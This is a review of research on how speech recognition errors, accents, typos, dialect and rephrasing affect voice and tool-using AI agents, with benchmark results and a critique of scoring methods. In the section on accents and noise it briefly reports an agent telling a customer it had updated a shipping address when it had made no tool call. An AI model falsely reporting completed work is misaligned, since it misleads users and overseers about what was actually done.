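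The agents often failed to correct an error even when they checked for one. The first value they recorded was wrong in 42% to 69% of fields, depending on the model. After an agent asked for a spelling or read a wrong value back, it ended up with the right value only 24% to 37% of the time. Sometimes it repeated the mistake or invented another value. Instructions to spell or read back, correct and confirm every value raised the pass rate across all three conditions by 14 to 31 points and added 21 to 28 seconds to each call.

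Most service calls require several values, which raises the chance that at least one is wrong. In tasks with three fields, the agents recorded 75% of the individual values correctly but got all three right in only 53% of calls.

Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, found similar failures in 242 retail and telecom test conversations. The software misheard names, order numbers, phone numbers, email addresses and web addresses. Some customers gave their phone number in the format the agent had requested, but the agent still asked for it again or transferred them to a person. Spelling out a name sometimes didn't help either. The researchers don't report how often each kind of error occurred.

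### Accents and noise in whole calls

If a voice agent mishears a customer's name at the start of a call, it may be unable to find the account and continue. In *τ-Voice*, Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) tested voice agents on 278 tasks from τ²-Bench, using a simulated customer who speaks. GPT-5 completed 85% of the tasks by text. Three voice models from late 2025 and early 2026 that process audio directly completed 31% to 51% with clear American speech, and 26% to 38% with varied accents, background noise and interruptions.

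GPT-5 is also a stronger reasoner, so the difference from it doesn't measure speech errors alone. GPT-4.1, a text model without a reasoning mode, completed 54%, only slightly more than the best voice model under clear conditions.

On the 114 shop tasks, the researchers added each difficulty separately.

| Condition | Google | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear American speech | 45% | 71% | 48% |
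| Noise | 40% | 67% | 46% |
| Accents | 44% | 60% | 30% |
| Interruptions and other turn-taking | 33% | 57% | 52% |
| All of these | 30% | 45% | 39% |

Accents lowered xAI's result by 18 points and Google's by 1. Small differences in this table are unreliable. For example, xAI gained 4 points with interruptions, but that is only about five tasks, and interruptions are unlikely to have helped. The accents came from synthetic voices, each with its own personality, so the test can't separate the effect of the accent from that of the customer's manner, as Bogavelli and colleagues point out.

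Bogavelli and colleagues changed only the accent, using a French-accented voice, on 90 tasks that each system attempted three times. The cascades' task completion rate fell by 10 points on average, and the worst fell by 17. None of the three systems that process speech directly had a significant loss of accuracy. With both the accent and café noise, the cascades lost 19 points on average and the direct systems lost no more than 5. Direct processing may help with accents, but xAI's result in *τ-Voice* suggests that it doesn't always.

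Better recognition alone wouldn't fix these agents. Two people reviewed 91 failed calls from *τ-Voice* and attributed 26 to transcription errors by the agent and 29 to logic errors. Agents most often had trouble identifying the customer, even when the customer spelled a name letter by letter. In other calls, the agent understood the request but didn't carry it out. One agent told the customer it had updated a shipping address but had made no tool call.

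### Differences between languages

*τ-Multilingual* (Ray, dos Santos Paiva and colleagues, 2026) tested newer voice models in 4,500 simulated calls across six languages. Native speakers reviewed the language rules, the voices and sample calls. Average task completion in Spanish, Brazilian Portuguese and Hindi was within 3.2 points of English, but it was 8.4 points below English in Mandarin and 14.7 points below English in Korean.

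Much of the loss in Korean and Mandarin came from failures to find the customer's record. In repeated tests of the OpenAI and Google models, exact lookups succeeded in 81% to 85% of English calls, 60% to 74% of Mandarin calls and 26% to 56% of Korean calls. Mishearing caused some of these failures, but agents also often entered the two parts of Korean and Chinese names in the wrong fields, because those names put the family name first.

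The script used for names in the database may also matter, although the evidence is weak. Replacing names in Roman letters with names in Chinese characters raised one OpenAI model's Mandarin result from 37% to 53%. The equivalent change in Hindi lowered its result from 63% to 37%. Each figure comes from only 30 tasks.

Each language had its own voices, names and customer personalities, so the gaps are between whole localised systems and don't measure how difficult each language is. Most callers spoke only one language, though one Hindi persona mixed Hindi and English. CS3-Bench found large performance losses when Mandarin questions contained English words, so callers who mix languages may have more trouble than these averages suggest.

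### Testing systems that process audio directly

When a model takes audio directly, evaluators have to change the audio and judge the result by what the agent does, because there is no input transcript to edit or to calculate WER from. Some systems produce a transcript afterwards, but it isn't a reliable record of how the model interpreted the speech. Tay and colleagues note that an agent can often continue a conversation sensibly even when this later transcript contains errors.

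The scoring also has to differ between cascades and direct systems. Bogavelli and colleagues judge the language model's reasoning in a cascade against the transcript it received. If the recogniser got the order number wrong and the model used that number, the task fails but the model's reasoning score doesn't drop. A direct system also has to interpret the speech, so they compare its behaviour with what the caller meant to say. The reasoning scores of the two designs therefore measure different things, but their task completion rates can be compared.

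Errors are also harder to locate in a direct system. Ray and Barres had agents log each value when they first captured it, to distinguish mishearings from failed corrections. Laskar and colleagues gave the same model the same task as text. If the model succeeds with text but repeatedly fails with audio, the speech is probably the cause.

Many of these tests, including *τ-Voice*, *τ-Elicitation* and *τ-Multilingual*, give the simulated customer a transcript of the agent's words instead of audio. If the agent mispronounces a correct order number when reading it back, the simulated customer won't notice. Ray and Barres found clear speech defects in 2% to 4% of the agents' utterances, but none of these defects affected the scores. In *EVA-Bench*, both sides communicate by audio, and a separate model checks whether the agent pronounced codes, dates and amounts correctly.

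## Making a simulated user write imperfectly through a conversation

An evaluator can prepare a misspelled version of a single test message in advance. In a live conversation, each user turn depends on the assistant's last reply, so the evaluator has to introduce errors during the conversation. One design instructs the simulated user to write with errors. The other has the simulated user write without errors, and a separate program alters each message before the assistant receives it.

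| | Instructing the simulated user | Altering its clean messages |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The prompt can request an error rate, but the model may not keep to it | A rule-based program sets the rate and the kinds of error |
| Consistency | The style may change between turns and between models | The rate stays the same, but one person's habitual misspellings need extra rules |
| Cost | No extra step, but more checking and rerunning | Almost nothing for rules, or one more model call per message |
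| Repeatability | New errors on every run, with no clean version | The same errors for the same text and random settings, with the clean version saved |

The saved clean version shows exactly what the program changed in the message before a failure. But even this design can't repeat a whole conversation, because the simulated user words its messages differently on every run.

Evaluators also have to choose whether the simulated user's own record of the conversation contains the clean or the altered version of its messages. With the clean version, the simulated user behaves like a person who hasn't noticed their typos. If the record contains the altered messages instead, the model may start copying the errors, and the program then adds more.

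Giving a simulated user a list of typing habits adds another demand to a prompt that models already follow imperfectly. *From Conversation to Query Execution* (2025), a benchmark for agents that search hospital records, lists the errors that forced reruns of its simulated conversations. In 41.8% of them the simulated user left out a condition, and in 15.4% it broke the style rules, for example by using phrases typical of AI. Correcting one kind of error sometimes introduced another.

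Shim and colleagues compared the two designs on the same booking tasks, but tested short and cut-off messages instead of typos. One simulated user had only a prompt describing the behaviour. The other wrote a clean message, which separate modules then shortened or cut off. The table shows the share of tasks that GPT-4.1-mini completed.

| Simulated user's behaviour | Prompt only | Separate modules |
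|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 93.5% | 92.7% |
| Incomplete messages and impatience | 92.4% | 80.1% |
| Incomplete messages and requests for unavailable services | 90.4% | 78.1% |
| Incomplete messages and digressions | 87.6% | 76.1% |

Missing information can't explain the difference, because the researchers counted only conversations in which the user had given the agent everything it needed. The prompted model apparently produced a milder version of the behaviour. The bigger loss doesn't prove that the modules are more realistic, but human annotators also preferred the modules' conversations, and did so in every comparison for incomplete messages.

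### The typo persona

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, used simulated users to train assistants. One of their personas has the label "Incomplete Utterances", but its prompt mostly describes careless typing. It tells the model to play a person who types "quickly and carelessly", with these habits:

- swapped, missing or doubled letters and missed spaces, in "roughly 1 in 5 words"
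- phonetic shortcuts, skipped punctuation and some missing words, as in "can u fix ths"
- no self-correction ("Do not go back and fix your own typos")
- questions that show genuine confusion
- a steady focus on the task

Asking for confusion changes more than the wording, and the prompt has no instruction to keep names or numbers intact. The study's default persona has a similar problem. Along with occasional misspellings, it includes incorrect dates and wrong information, which can change the task.

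For each training conversation, Suh and colleagues drew a persona at random from a pool that also included impatient users and users who ask side questions. They tested the trained assistants on 1,024 tasks from real conversations. The assistant trained with the persona pool beat the untrained one in 61.3% of comparisons, and an assistant trained with only the default persona beat it in 59.9%. In direct comparisons between the two trained assistants, the one trained with the pool won 51.0%, with a margin of error of 2.8 points. The extra personas therefore made little or no difference. The results aren't broken down by persona, so we can't tell what the typing errors contributed.

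### Why capable models clean up the text

Stronger models aren't necessarily better at producing nonstandard writing. When Zhou and colleagues requested typos for AgentRobustBench, stronger models tended to correct them or refuse to write them. Even leading models reverted to standard grammar when Oh and colleagues asked for dialect. Both teams had models rewrite text, so neither measured whether a simulated user's style fades over a long conversation.

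They didn't test the cause either. One likely explanation is that developers train assistants to write clear, correct text, which conflicts with a request for errors. Standard spelling and grammar are also far more common than any particular error in the text models learn from. Using a more capable model may not solve this problem. Suh and colleagues found that using a larger or newer model to play the user didn't significantly improve the assistants they trained, and they suggest that more fluent messages aren't necessarily more like human ones.

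Silent correction can make an assistant look robust when it has received almost no errors. Evaluators should therefore measure and report the error rate in the messages the assistant received, not the rate specified in the prompt.

### Errors and repair in a booking

Suppose a customer wants to move a train booking, and a typo program alters each message.

| User turn | Clean | Altered |
|---|---|---|
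| 1 | I'd like to move my train booking to Thursday. The order number is R5830217. | Id liek to move my trian booking to Thursday. The order numebr is R5830217. |
| 2 | The 10:40, please, with two seats together. | The 10:40, plese, with two seats togehter. |
| 3 | Yes, go ahead. Please charge my gift card. | Yes, go ahed. Plese charge my gift card. |

After the first message, the assistant finds the order and lists Thursday's trains. After the second, it restates the new booking and asks for confirmation.

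The program must keep the order number, day, time, number of seats and payment method unchanged. Masking these values and restoring them afterwards, as Chen and colleagues did for dialect, is safer than asking a model not to change them. Zhou and colleagues used a prompt that told the model not to change numbers, dates or proper nouns, but an audit of 50 misspelled requests found one with the misspelled names "Jonh" and "Dr. Smmith".

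If the typo program turns R5830217 into R5830271, the assistant cannot tell the right number from the message. If no such order exists, the assistant can ask the customer to resend the number, but this takes an extra turn, and the program may corrupt the number again. If the number belongs to another customer, the assistant may refuse to continue, or it may change that customer's order. *τ-Knowledge* (2026), a benchmark for conversational agents, treats invented verification details as critical errors by the simulated user, because they can make a task impossible even for an agent that does everything right. Annotators found critical errors in only 4 of its 194 sampled conversations. A typo program that alters order numbers could make such errors much more common.

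Evaluators who want to study lost or damaged values can have the simulated user resend them later, as Shim and colleagues' software does.

A misspelled day is less obviously dangerous. Suppose the program fails to protect "Thursday" and drops the *h*, giving "Tursday". Someone typing "Tuesday" could produce the same string by hitting *r* instead of the neighbouring *e*. If the assistant reads it as Tuesday, it lists Tuesday's trains, and the customer's clear reply, "The 10:40, please", selects a train on the wrong day.

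If the assistant asks the customer to confirm "the 10:40 on Tuesday", the customer can correct the misread day before anything changes. If it asks only whether to book the 10:40, a "yes" from the customer completes the wrong booking. The misreading can persist even if every message after the first is free of typos.

The result of such a test therefore depends partly on how carefully the simulated user checks what the assistant says. A simulated user that accepts every restatement will make repair look too rare, while one that compares each detail with its instructions will make it look too easy. *PersonaForge* (Lv, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 16,000 sessions with AI agents and found that users explicitly corrected the agent in 38.7% of the sessions with more than one user turn. Most of these corrections concerned lost context, so the figure doesn't show how often people catch a misread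 typo. *CoPrUS* (2024) adds miscommunications to 18% of the dialogues in a set of recorded booking chats, but that rate was chosen based on studies of spoken dialogue.

Repair is harder when the assistant ignores the misspelled part of a message, because the user may have no false statement to correct. In *LLM-empowered Chatbots for Psychiatrist and Patient Simulation* (2023), a patient told a ChatGPT-based doctor, "My sleep quality is por", and the chatbot didn't ask further about sleep. The researchers believe it would have asked if the patient had spelled "poor" correctly, though this is only one example from an old model.

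### Altering only the first turn

A test that alters only the opening message measures how well the assistant recovers from one imperfect message, because the clean messages that follow can help it correct an early misreading. When every message contains errors, the assistant must also interpret errors in the user's corrections and in short answers, which give it little context.

Altering more messages also creates more chances for mistakes. If each altered message had an independent 3% chance of causing an uncorrected mistake, the chance of at least one over five messages would be about 14%. The actual risk may grow more slowly, because users repeat information and an assistant may adapt to their spelling.

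Testing only the first turn also misses information that users give later. In Lv and colleagues' data, 75.9% of sessions had more than one user turn, and half of those had at least ten.

Suh and colleagues' typo persona has the opposite limitation. It affected only the second turn onward, because the opening message came from a real user. Evaluators could separate the effects of first-turn and later errors by running the same tasks with errors in the first turn only, in later turns only, in all turns and in none.

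### Simulators fitted to real users

Evaluators can also train a simulated user on real conversations. Suh and colleagues trained a model on the user messages from about 269,000 WildChat conversations. It probably picked up some of the users' spelling errors along with their phrasing, but evaluators can't set its error rate or recover an error-free version of its messages. The researchers also expect such a model to struggle with the long instructions in τ-bench.

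Lv and colleagues kept a prompted model and based its behaviour on statistics from real users. Their prompts specify message length, formality and emoji use, but describe personality in general terms because sample messages made the simulated users too similar.

*CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) introduces a more flexible method called Calibrated User Embeddings (CUE). One model turns the user's side of a real conversation into a list of numbers that represents the person's behaviour and style. A second model turns those numbers into written instructions, and the software adds these and eight example messages to the simulated user's ordinary prompt. Evaluators can use CUE to imitate a particular person, or they can generate new lists of numbers to create new users. Because the instructions and examples are plain text, they work with any model that can follow a prompt.

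Kantharuban and Mueller tested whether simulated users led to the same outcomes as real ones. They used 483 conversations in which people had worked through τ²-Bench airline and shop tasks with GPT-5.2. The model succeeded 61% of the time. The table shows by how many percentage points the success rate with simulated users differed from that figure. PPol and RealUserSim are two other ways of writing personas.

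| Model playing the user | No persona | PPol | RealUserSim | CUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 | 45 | 43 | 35 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 9 | 22 | 11 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 21 | 34 | 32 | 12 |

For every model, CUE either came closer than the other personas or tied with the best result, but it clearly improved on having no persona only with Gemini. Simulated users who sound human can still produce unrealistic outcomes. With GPT-5.4 Mini, a model judge found PPol's users the hardest to distinguish from people, yet their success rate was 22 points off. CUE changes behaviour and style together, so it can't show how much wording alone affects an agent.

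### Studies of wording over whole conversations

Very few studies change only the surface wording throughout a live conversation, but *MedRoundsQA* (Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) comes close. It turns 1,387 medical exam cases into consultations between an AI doctor and a simulated patient, and gives the same clinical facts to patients who differ in education, fluency, occupation and emotional tone. Diagnostic accuracy was about 7 to 8 points lower with the least educated patients than with the most educated, and broken English also lowered it substantially. These losses are large given that most models diagnosed fewer than 40% of cases correctly in conversation.

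But the personas also changed what the patients mentioned. In one published example, a patient with low health literacy talks about eating too much salt, while a better-informed patient with the same illness mentions rapid weight gain and swelling. The doctor therefore gets different information as well as different wording.

*The Dialogue That Heals* (2025) made a simulated patient more difficult in stages, first limiting what the patient disclosed and then adding varied language and noise. The second stage further lowered GPT-4o mini's performance and lengthened the consultations, although the model's scores for clarity and empathy rose. That stage included emotional replies, so it changed more than the wording.

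Other studies with similar aims test different kinds of noise or a different task. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026) gives agents contradictory instructions and irrelevant details, not misspellings or dialect. *Evaluating Robustness of Dialogue Summarization Models* (2023) adds typos and grammatical errors to recorded conversations, but the model only summarises them, so an error can't change what anyone says next.

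Human participants provide real wording over whole conversations, but they differ in more than wording. In *Lost in Simulation*, people worked through τ-bench shop tasks with GPT-4o. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American English. The difference remained significant after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. But the participants decided what to say and when to stop, so the 11-point gap can't be attributed to dialect alone.

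## Tool-using agents given noisy requests

An agent can understand every word of a misspelled message and still do the wrong thing, because it has to pass some of those words on to software that doesn't correct spelling. A misspelled request to return a water bottle goes through four stages:

| Stage | What the agent does | How a typo can cause a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Tool choice | Reads "retrun the watter bottle" and picks the tool for returns | It picks a similar tool, such as the one for exchanges, or no tool |
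| Argument filling | Looks up the bottle's item code and copies the order number from the message | It copies a misspelled value, or "corrects" a value that was right |
| Execution | Sends the call to the shop's software | The software finds no matching record, or the wrong one |
| Reply | Tells the customer what happened | It reports success although the call failed or changed the wrong record |

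A misspelling such as "watter bottle" does no harm if the agent finds the bottle in the order and uses its item code. Names, email addresses and free text are riskier because the agent often copies them straight from the message into the tool call. The agent has to tolerate misspellings in ordinary words but reproduce these values exactly, and the message doesn't mark which text needs to be exact.

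When Zhou and colleagues audited their typos, they found the misspelled names "Jonh" and "Dr. Smmith" in a request to register a hospital appointment. An agent could easily choose the right tool and still fail by copying "Jonh" into the call, because the expected answer still uses the original name, "John". Correcting the spelling would pass the test, but an agent that habitually did so would enter the wrong name for a patient who really is called Jonh.

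Another audited request contained the misspelling "presure" in the health data that the user wanted to record. The model that checked the requests gave this one full marks because its meaning was clear. But an agent that copied "presure" into the tool call would probably fail an exact comparison with the expected text. Checking only that a message still makes sense can therefore miss damaged arguments.

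An agent can fail by copying text that contains no typo. In a bug report that Zhou and colleagues cite, a tool's description gave "1h ago" as a default time. Agents copied this exactly, and the software rejected it because it accepted only formats such as "-1h".

### Typos and rephrasing in AgentRobustBench

AgentRobustBench reports that changes to the text an agent reads lower accuracy by less than 5%. That figure averages four kinds of change, only two of which affect the user's message. The other two reword the documentation for the tools and their parameters. The table separates them and adds the benchmark's other three groups, which change the tools or their behaviour. Losses are in percentage points, and the second column gives the average over all 21 models.

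| Change | Average loss | Loss for o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Typos in the request | 7.7 | 9.0 |
| Rephrased request | 2.1 | 8.5 |
| Reworded tool descriptions | 0.3 | −1.0 (a gain) |
| Reworded parameter descriptions | 0.7 | 3.0 |
| Duplicate or similar tools | 15 | 16 |
| Misleading tool metadata | 41 | 33 |
| Runtime errors | 29 | 28 |

Typos alone lowered the scores of 17 of the 21 models by more than 5 points. The reworded documentation had small effects, which bring down the average effect, so the headline figure is not an estimate of the damage from typos.

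The published uncertainty for each model is about 9 or 10 points either way, so most of the individual losses from typos could be due to chance. These intervals appear to ignore the pairing of clean and misspelled requests, so they are probably wider than necessary. All 21 models lost accuracy, by 3 to 13 points. They attempted the same 199 tasks, so their losses are not 21 independent confirmations, but a real loss is much more likely than none.

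The prompt specified two to four typos per message, which is mild in a long message but severe in a short one. One short request became "Pleas tell me teh definiton of teh word 'hello'", with errors in four of its nine words. The prompt excluded technical terms, names and numbers from the typos, but one published example contains "Polymorpism", although the gene identifier in the same request was unchanged.

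The scoring could miss some errors caused by noisy requests. The rule for 51 of the 199 tasks, which come from a benchmark called ToolEyes, compares the name of the tool and doesn't mention arguments. An agent that chose the right tool but copied a misspelled value could still pass those tasks. Zhou and colleagues list copied errors among the ways agents failed, but don't report how often they occurred.

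The models tested are also a limitation. Twenty of the 21 have between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, including two that the researchers trained on perturbed tasks. The only commercial model, o4-mini, dates from 2025. It had the largest loss from rephrasing, although the interval for that loss runs from slightly below zero to about 18 points.

Rewording the tools' documentation had almost no effect on average, but it changed individual results. In one task, a small model correctly looked up a company's members. With a reworded description of the lookup tool, the same model treated the tool as unable to do what the user wanted and made no call.

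Tool descriptions can matter much more when several tools could do the job. Faghih, Wang and colleagues, in *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*, found that some edits to a tool's description drastically increased how often models chose it over competing tools. This is compatible with AgentRobustBench's result, because rewording a description without changing its meaning is unlikely to affect the model's choice when only one tool fits the request.

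### The larger losses from tools

Misleading metadata and runtime errors seem to do far more harm than anything a user might type, but part of the difference comes from how the benchmark defines a correct response.

In the metadata tests, the agent can choose between two nearly identical tools with different advertised costs or response times. Most published examples also add a line to the user's message, such as "Please use a cost-effective option." This gives the agent a new requirement, so these tests go beyond rewording.

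Most of the loss in stronger models comes from two of the six metadata tests, which shorten the name of the correct tool. For the request "What is the capital of Brazil?", the original tool was `country_info.capital`. The test added a tool named `cou_info.cap`, and only calls to that tool counted as correct. A model that called the original tool with "Brazil" scored zero, although the user had expressed no preference between tools and the call would seem to answer the question. o4-mini lost about 60 points on each of these two tests and 10 to 16 points on each of the other four.

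The runtime tests return an error after the agent's first call and score what it does next. An agent gets credit for retrying with the right tool but none for giving up. This makes sense for a timeout, where o4-mini lost 9 points, but less sense for invalid credentials, since the same call would fail again and telling the user is a reasonable response. o4-mini lost 61 points on the invalid-credentials error and 64 on one about too many requests, compared with 4 to 19 points on the other four errors.

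The metadata tests also leave out the 51 ToolEyes tasks, while the clean score includes them, so the loss compares scores on different sets of tasks. Tools that return errors or have confusing names are probably still a bigger problem for these agents than typos, but how much bigger is less certain than it looks from the losses of 41 or 29 points, against 8 for typos.

### Rephrased requests and exact matching

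*On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling* (Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor, 2025) reports much larger losses from rephrasing. The researchers had Llama 3.1 70B reword the requests in 200 single-message tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a standard test of tool calls. In a separate condition, they kept the original requests and added about three related tools to each task. The table gives accuracy for eight of the models they tested.

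| Model | Original | Rephrased request | More tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 97.5% | 85.0% | 96.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 96.5% | 82.5% | 92.5% |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 96.5% | 83.5% | 95.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.5% | 78.5% | 90.5% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 94.5% | 77.0% | 87.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 92.5% | 76.5% | 87.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.5% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| o1-mini | 90.5% | 77.0% | 88.5% |

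In this study, rephrasing requests reduced the performance of the five open-weight models by 13% to 19% in relative terms. Zhou and colleagues summarise that range as the effect of changes to requests and toolkits, but it covers only rephrased requests. Adding tools reduced the performance of the eight models by 1% to 8%. Rephrasing reduced it by an average of 14 percentage points, compared with 2 in AgentRobustBench.

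| | Zhou and colleagues | Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 199 from five benchmarks, including 32 from BFCL | 200 from BFCL |
| Accuracy on original requests | 52% to 78% | 90.5% to 97.5% |
| Instruction for rewording | Leave names, places, numbers, dates and other specific entities unchanged | Preserve the meaning, including numbers and names |
| Scoring of arguments | Rules differ by source, some of them lenient | Exact match with a list of accepted values |

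The models in the BFCL study lost more accuracy even though they were far more accurate on the original requests, so weaker models can't explain the gap. Their starting accuracy was about 1.4 times as high, which gave them more correct answers to lose, but their average loss was nearly seven times as large.

A better explanation is the combination of how names were worded and how answers were scored. Many of the BFCL rewordings changed the form of a name. For example, a question about the humidity in "Miami,Florida" became one about "Miami,FL". Agents that received the reworded question entered "Miami, FL" as the location, which a person would accept. The scoring program marked it wrong because it accepted only "Miami", "Miami, Florida" or "FL".

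Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor found that 70% to 90% of the errors after rephrasing were mismatched values, and they attribute most of the failures to the scoring. If all those mismatches were acceptable values that the answer list left out, the average loss would shrink from 14 points to about 4 at most, close to the result in AgentRobustBench. But some of the mismatches may have been real mistakes, and the researchers don't count how many.

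AgentRobustBench also used exact matching for much of its scoring, including on its BFCL tasks. This probably did less harm there because the rewording instructions kept names and places in their original form. Strict scoring is a problem mainly when rewording changes how a value is written but not what it refers to.

Two experiments could test this explanation. One would rescore the existing BFCL calls with a method that recognises equivalent values, which Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor propose but leave to future work. The other would reword the same requests but keep all names unchanged. If the scoring is mainly responsible, either change should remove most of the loss.

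More lenient scoring can accept wrong values, though. A weather service might accept both "Miami, FL" and "Miami, Florida", but a customer database might find a record under only one spelling. A similarity score could also accept an order number with one wrong digit. Evaluators can avoid both problems by comparing codes such as order numbers exactly and running other values through the tool to see whether they produce the same result.

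Requests that mix languages would make these decisions harder. To act on "Mujhe kal ki flight cancel karni hai", an agent has to turn "kal", which can mean "yesterday" or "tomorrow", into the right date. If the user types a city's name in Hindi script, the agent also has to decide whether the booking software needs it in Roman letters. A scorer that accepts only English spellings could reject a call that would have worked. Neither AgentRobustBench nor the BFCL study includes mixed-language requests, so neither measures how often agents make these mistakes.

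### Locating the first failed stage

A final score doesn't show whether an agent misread the request or chose the right tool but filled in its arguments incorrectly. *ToolRobustBench* tries to separate these failures with tools that always return the same output for the same arguments. In one task, the user wants directions for a metro trip from a hotel to an exhibition centre. The correct tool calculates routes, but a similar tool estimates travel times and takes the same three arguments. An agent that chose the second tool could fill in every argument correctly and still return only the travel time.

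A program checks the agent's response in a fixed order:

1. Did the agent make a call?
2. Is the call in a valid format?
3. Does the named tool exist?
4. Is it the right tool?
5. Are all the required arguments there?
6. Do their values match the expected ones?
7. Did the call, or the agent's decision after seeing its result, succeed?

The program then checks whether an earlier error could have caused the visible one. If an agent picks the wrong tool, the arguments it fills in for that tool will also be wrong, but correcting them wouldn't help, so the program attributes the failure to tool choice.

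To test these attributions, the researchers assessed whether correcting only the attributed error would have made the task succeed in 98 failed cases. It would have in 71 of them (72%), and in 81% of the cases with changes to the user's request. It would not have in any of the 22 cases with several independent errors.

Seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini, averaged 77.3% success on changed requests and 97.9% on clean tasks. Distractions lowered success the most. The changed requests also included indirect wording, missing details and contradictions, so the overall drop of about 21 points doesn't measure the effect of indirect wording alone.

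The size of the loss also depended on how much the researchers changed the request. Light changes include minor rephrasing, while heavy ones can combine several alterations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 97% of the tasks with light changes, 87% with medium changes and 51% with heavy ones. The 97% result suggests that mildly indirect wording is not much of a problem for a strong model.

In ToolRobustBench, choosing the wrong tool was the original error in 89.9% of the failures on changed requests. In BFCL, by contrast, most errors after rephrasing were in the argument values. The toolkits probably explain much of the difference. The original BFCL tasks offered fewer than three tools on average, and these seemed unrelated, so choosing between them was easy. ToolRobustBench used 16 tools, some with very similar functions, and the distractions and contradictions in its changed requests could point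 to the wrong one.

A small experiment supports the diagnosis. The researchers told GPT-5.4 mini to reason step by step about the tools' arguments in 30 tasks with changed requests. It completed 21 tasks both with and without this instruction, as expected if most of its failures began with the choice of tool. When the researchers disguised the tools' names instead of changing the requests, adding readable names raised its score from 21 to 30 out of 30.

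### What AgentNoiseBench counts as user noise

*AgentNoiseBench* reports results for "user noise" over whole conversations, but most of its five noise categories change what the user communicates and not just the wording, so the results don't fill the gap left by single-message tests. The categories are ambiguous instructions, contradictory instructions, irrelevant information, drifting off the topic and probing the limits of the agent's knowledge.

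The researchers also made the noise deliberately difficult. They repeatedly adjusted the noise generator's prompt to find messages that lowered a strong agent's performance as much as possible while keeping the task solvable, so the results are closer to those of an attack.

On a sample of tasks from τ²-Bench, user noise lowered success rates by 2 to 12 percentage points, depending on the model. GPT-5.2 fell from 81% to 72%. Noise in the tools' output lowered its score further, to 61%. Contradictions were the most harmful kind of user noise, while ambiguity did relatively little harm. The researchers suggest that models can often use general knowledge to fill in an unclear request but can't reconstruct facts that a tool failed to return.

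User noise lowered scores on τ²-Bench by about 7 points on average, and typos lowered scores on AgentRobustBench by 7.7 points. The similarity is a coincidence, because the τ²-Bench figure comes from conversations with contradictory or distracting customers, while the AgentRobustBench figure comes from single messages with spelling errors, mostly sent to much smaller models.

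## Open-ended answers in writing, medicine and recommendations

Many different answers can be acceptable when a user asks for a letter of apology, advice about a rash or a list of good restaurants. This makes them harder to check than a refund, where a program can look in the shop's database to see whether the agent returned the right water bottle. An assistant may reply differently to a clean request and a misspelled one and still serve the user equally well both times.

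Researchers who study such tasks therefore have people or a model rate each reply's quality, or they reduce the reply to a decision, such as whether a patient should see a doctor, and count how often the decision changes. Some also compare the decision with what experts would advise. But the rater may have odd preferences, a changed decision isn't necessarily worse, and experts disagree with each other and may react to the wording themselves.

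### Second-language English in writing requests

In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) studied which features of second-language English affect the answers people get. They collected real requests from WildChat and ShareLM, another public collection of chatbot conversations, and kept five kinds of writing task: arguments and summaries, editing, personal messages, translation and fiction. They then had a model translate the Chinese-language requests into English at controlled levels of fluency. The resulting dataset, FABLE, contains 190,911 English versions.

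The levels come from a rubric for grading the essays of English learners. It rates five qualities, here on a scale from 1 to 4:

| Quality | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Content | Relevance and development of ideas |
| Organisation | Order, coherence and paragraphs |
| Vocabulary | Range and choice of words |
| Language use | Grammar and sentence structure |
| Mechanics | Spelling, punctuation and capital letters |

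For each Chinese request, the model wrote four versions that each kept every quality at the same level and ten that mixed levels at random. One low-level version begins "Your foreign friend want to introduce Chinese food to classmate, send email". A more fluent version begins "Your foreign friend is going to introduce Chinese cuisine to classmates". Both continue with a request for a reply of about 120 words that introduces Chinese food and recommends a dish.

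The researchers gave the same sample of 5,000 versions to 34 open-weight models with about 1 to 70 billion parameters. Another model rated the overall quality of each reply from 1 to 5. This judge received a fluent translation of the request instead of the version given to the tested model, so it couldn't mark a reply down simply because the request was in poor English.

The models' replies contained few spelling or grammatical errors, however many the request had. But requests with weaker content, organisation or vocabulary tended to get replies that were weaker in the same ways. The evidence for this comes from only three models, although the paper's conclusion attributes it to all 34. The pattern is similar to the simpler explanations that models gave to questions in African American English.

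In the analysis of all 34 models, each extra point on a single quality of the request added 0.04 to 0.14 points to the quality of the reply, with content and mechanics mattering most. A tenfold increase in model size added about 0.21 points. The effects add up, so a request one level lower on all four qualities in the analysis would get a reply that scores roughly 0.3 to 0.5 points lower. That is a larger drop than the user would see by switching to a model a tenth of the size. The analysis excluded a fifth quality, organisation, because it overlapped so much with the others, so it can't show whether weak organisation lowers the quality of the reply.

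On 100 replies, the judge's scores correlated only moderately (0.55) with the average rating of two human annotators, who agreed with each other fairly well. The judge's random mistakes should mostly cancel out over 170,000 replies, but a consistent bias wouldn't. If the judge scores elaborate replies higher than people do, it will exaggerate the harm when a plain request gets a plain answer. It could also understate the harm, since its average scores for models with 1 and 10 billion parameters differed by only 0.21 points, which suggests that it doesn't separate good replies from bad ones very sharply.

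It is also unclear whether a request with weak "content" is still the same request. For the lowest level, the translating model was told to produce ideas that are "vague, off-topic, or insufficient to evaluate". If the translation left out a detail, a model could answer the message it received well and still lose points, because the judge compared the reply with the full request. Human annotators gave 100 translations an average of 4.13 out of 5 for preserving the original meaning. The content level in the instructions made little difference to that score, so the translating model may have kept most details even when told to be vague. But the effects on reply quality are small enough that minor losses of meaning could account for some of them. The results for mechanics are better evidence about wording alone, because a misspelling or a missing comma rarely changes what the user wants.

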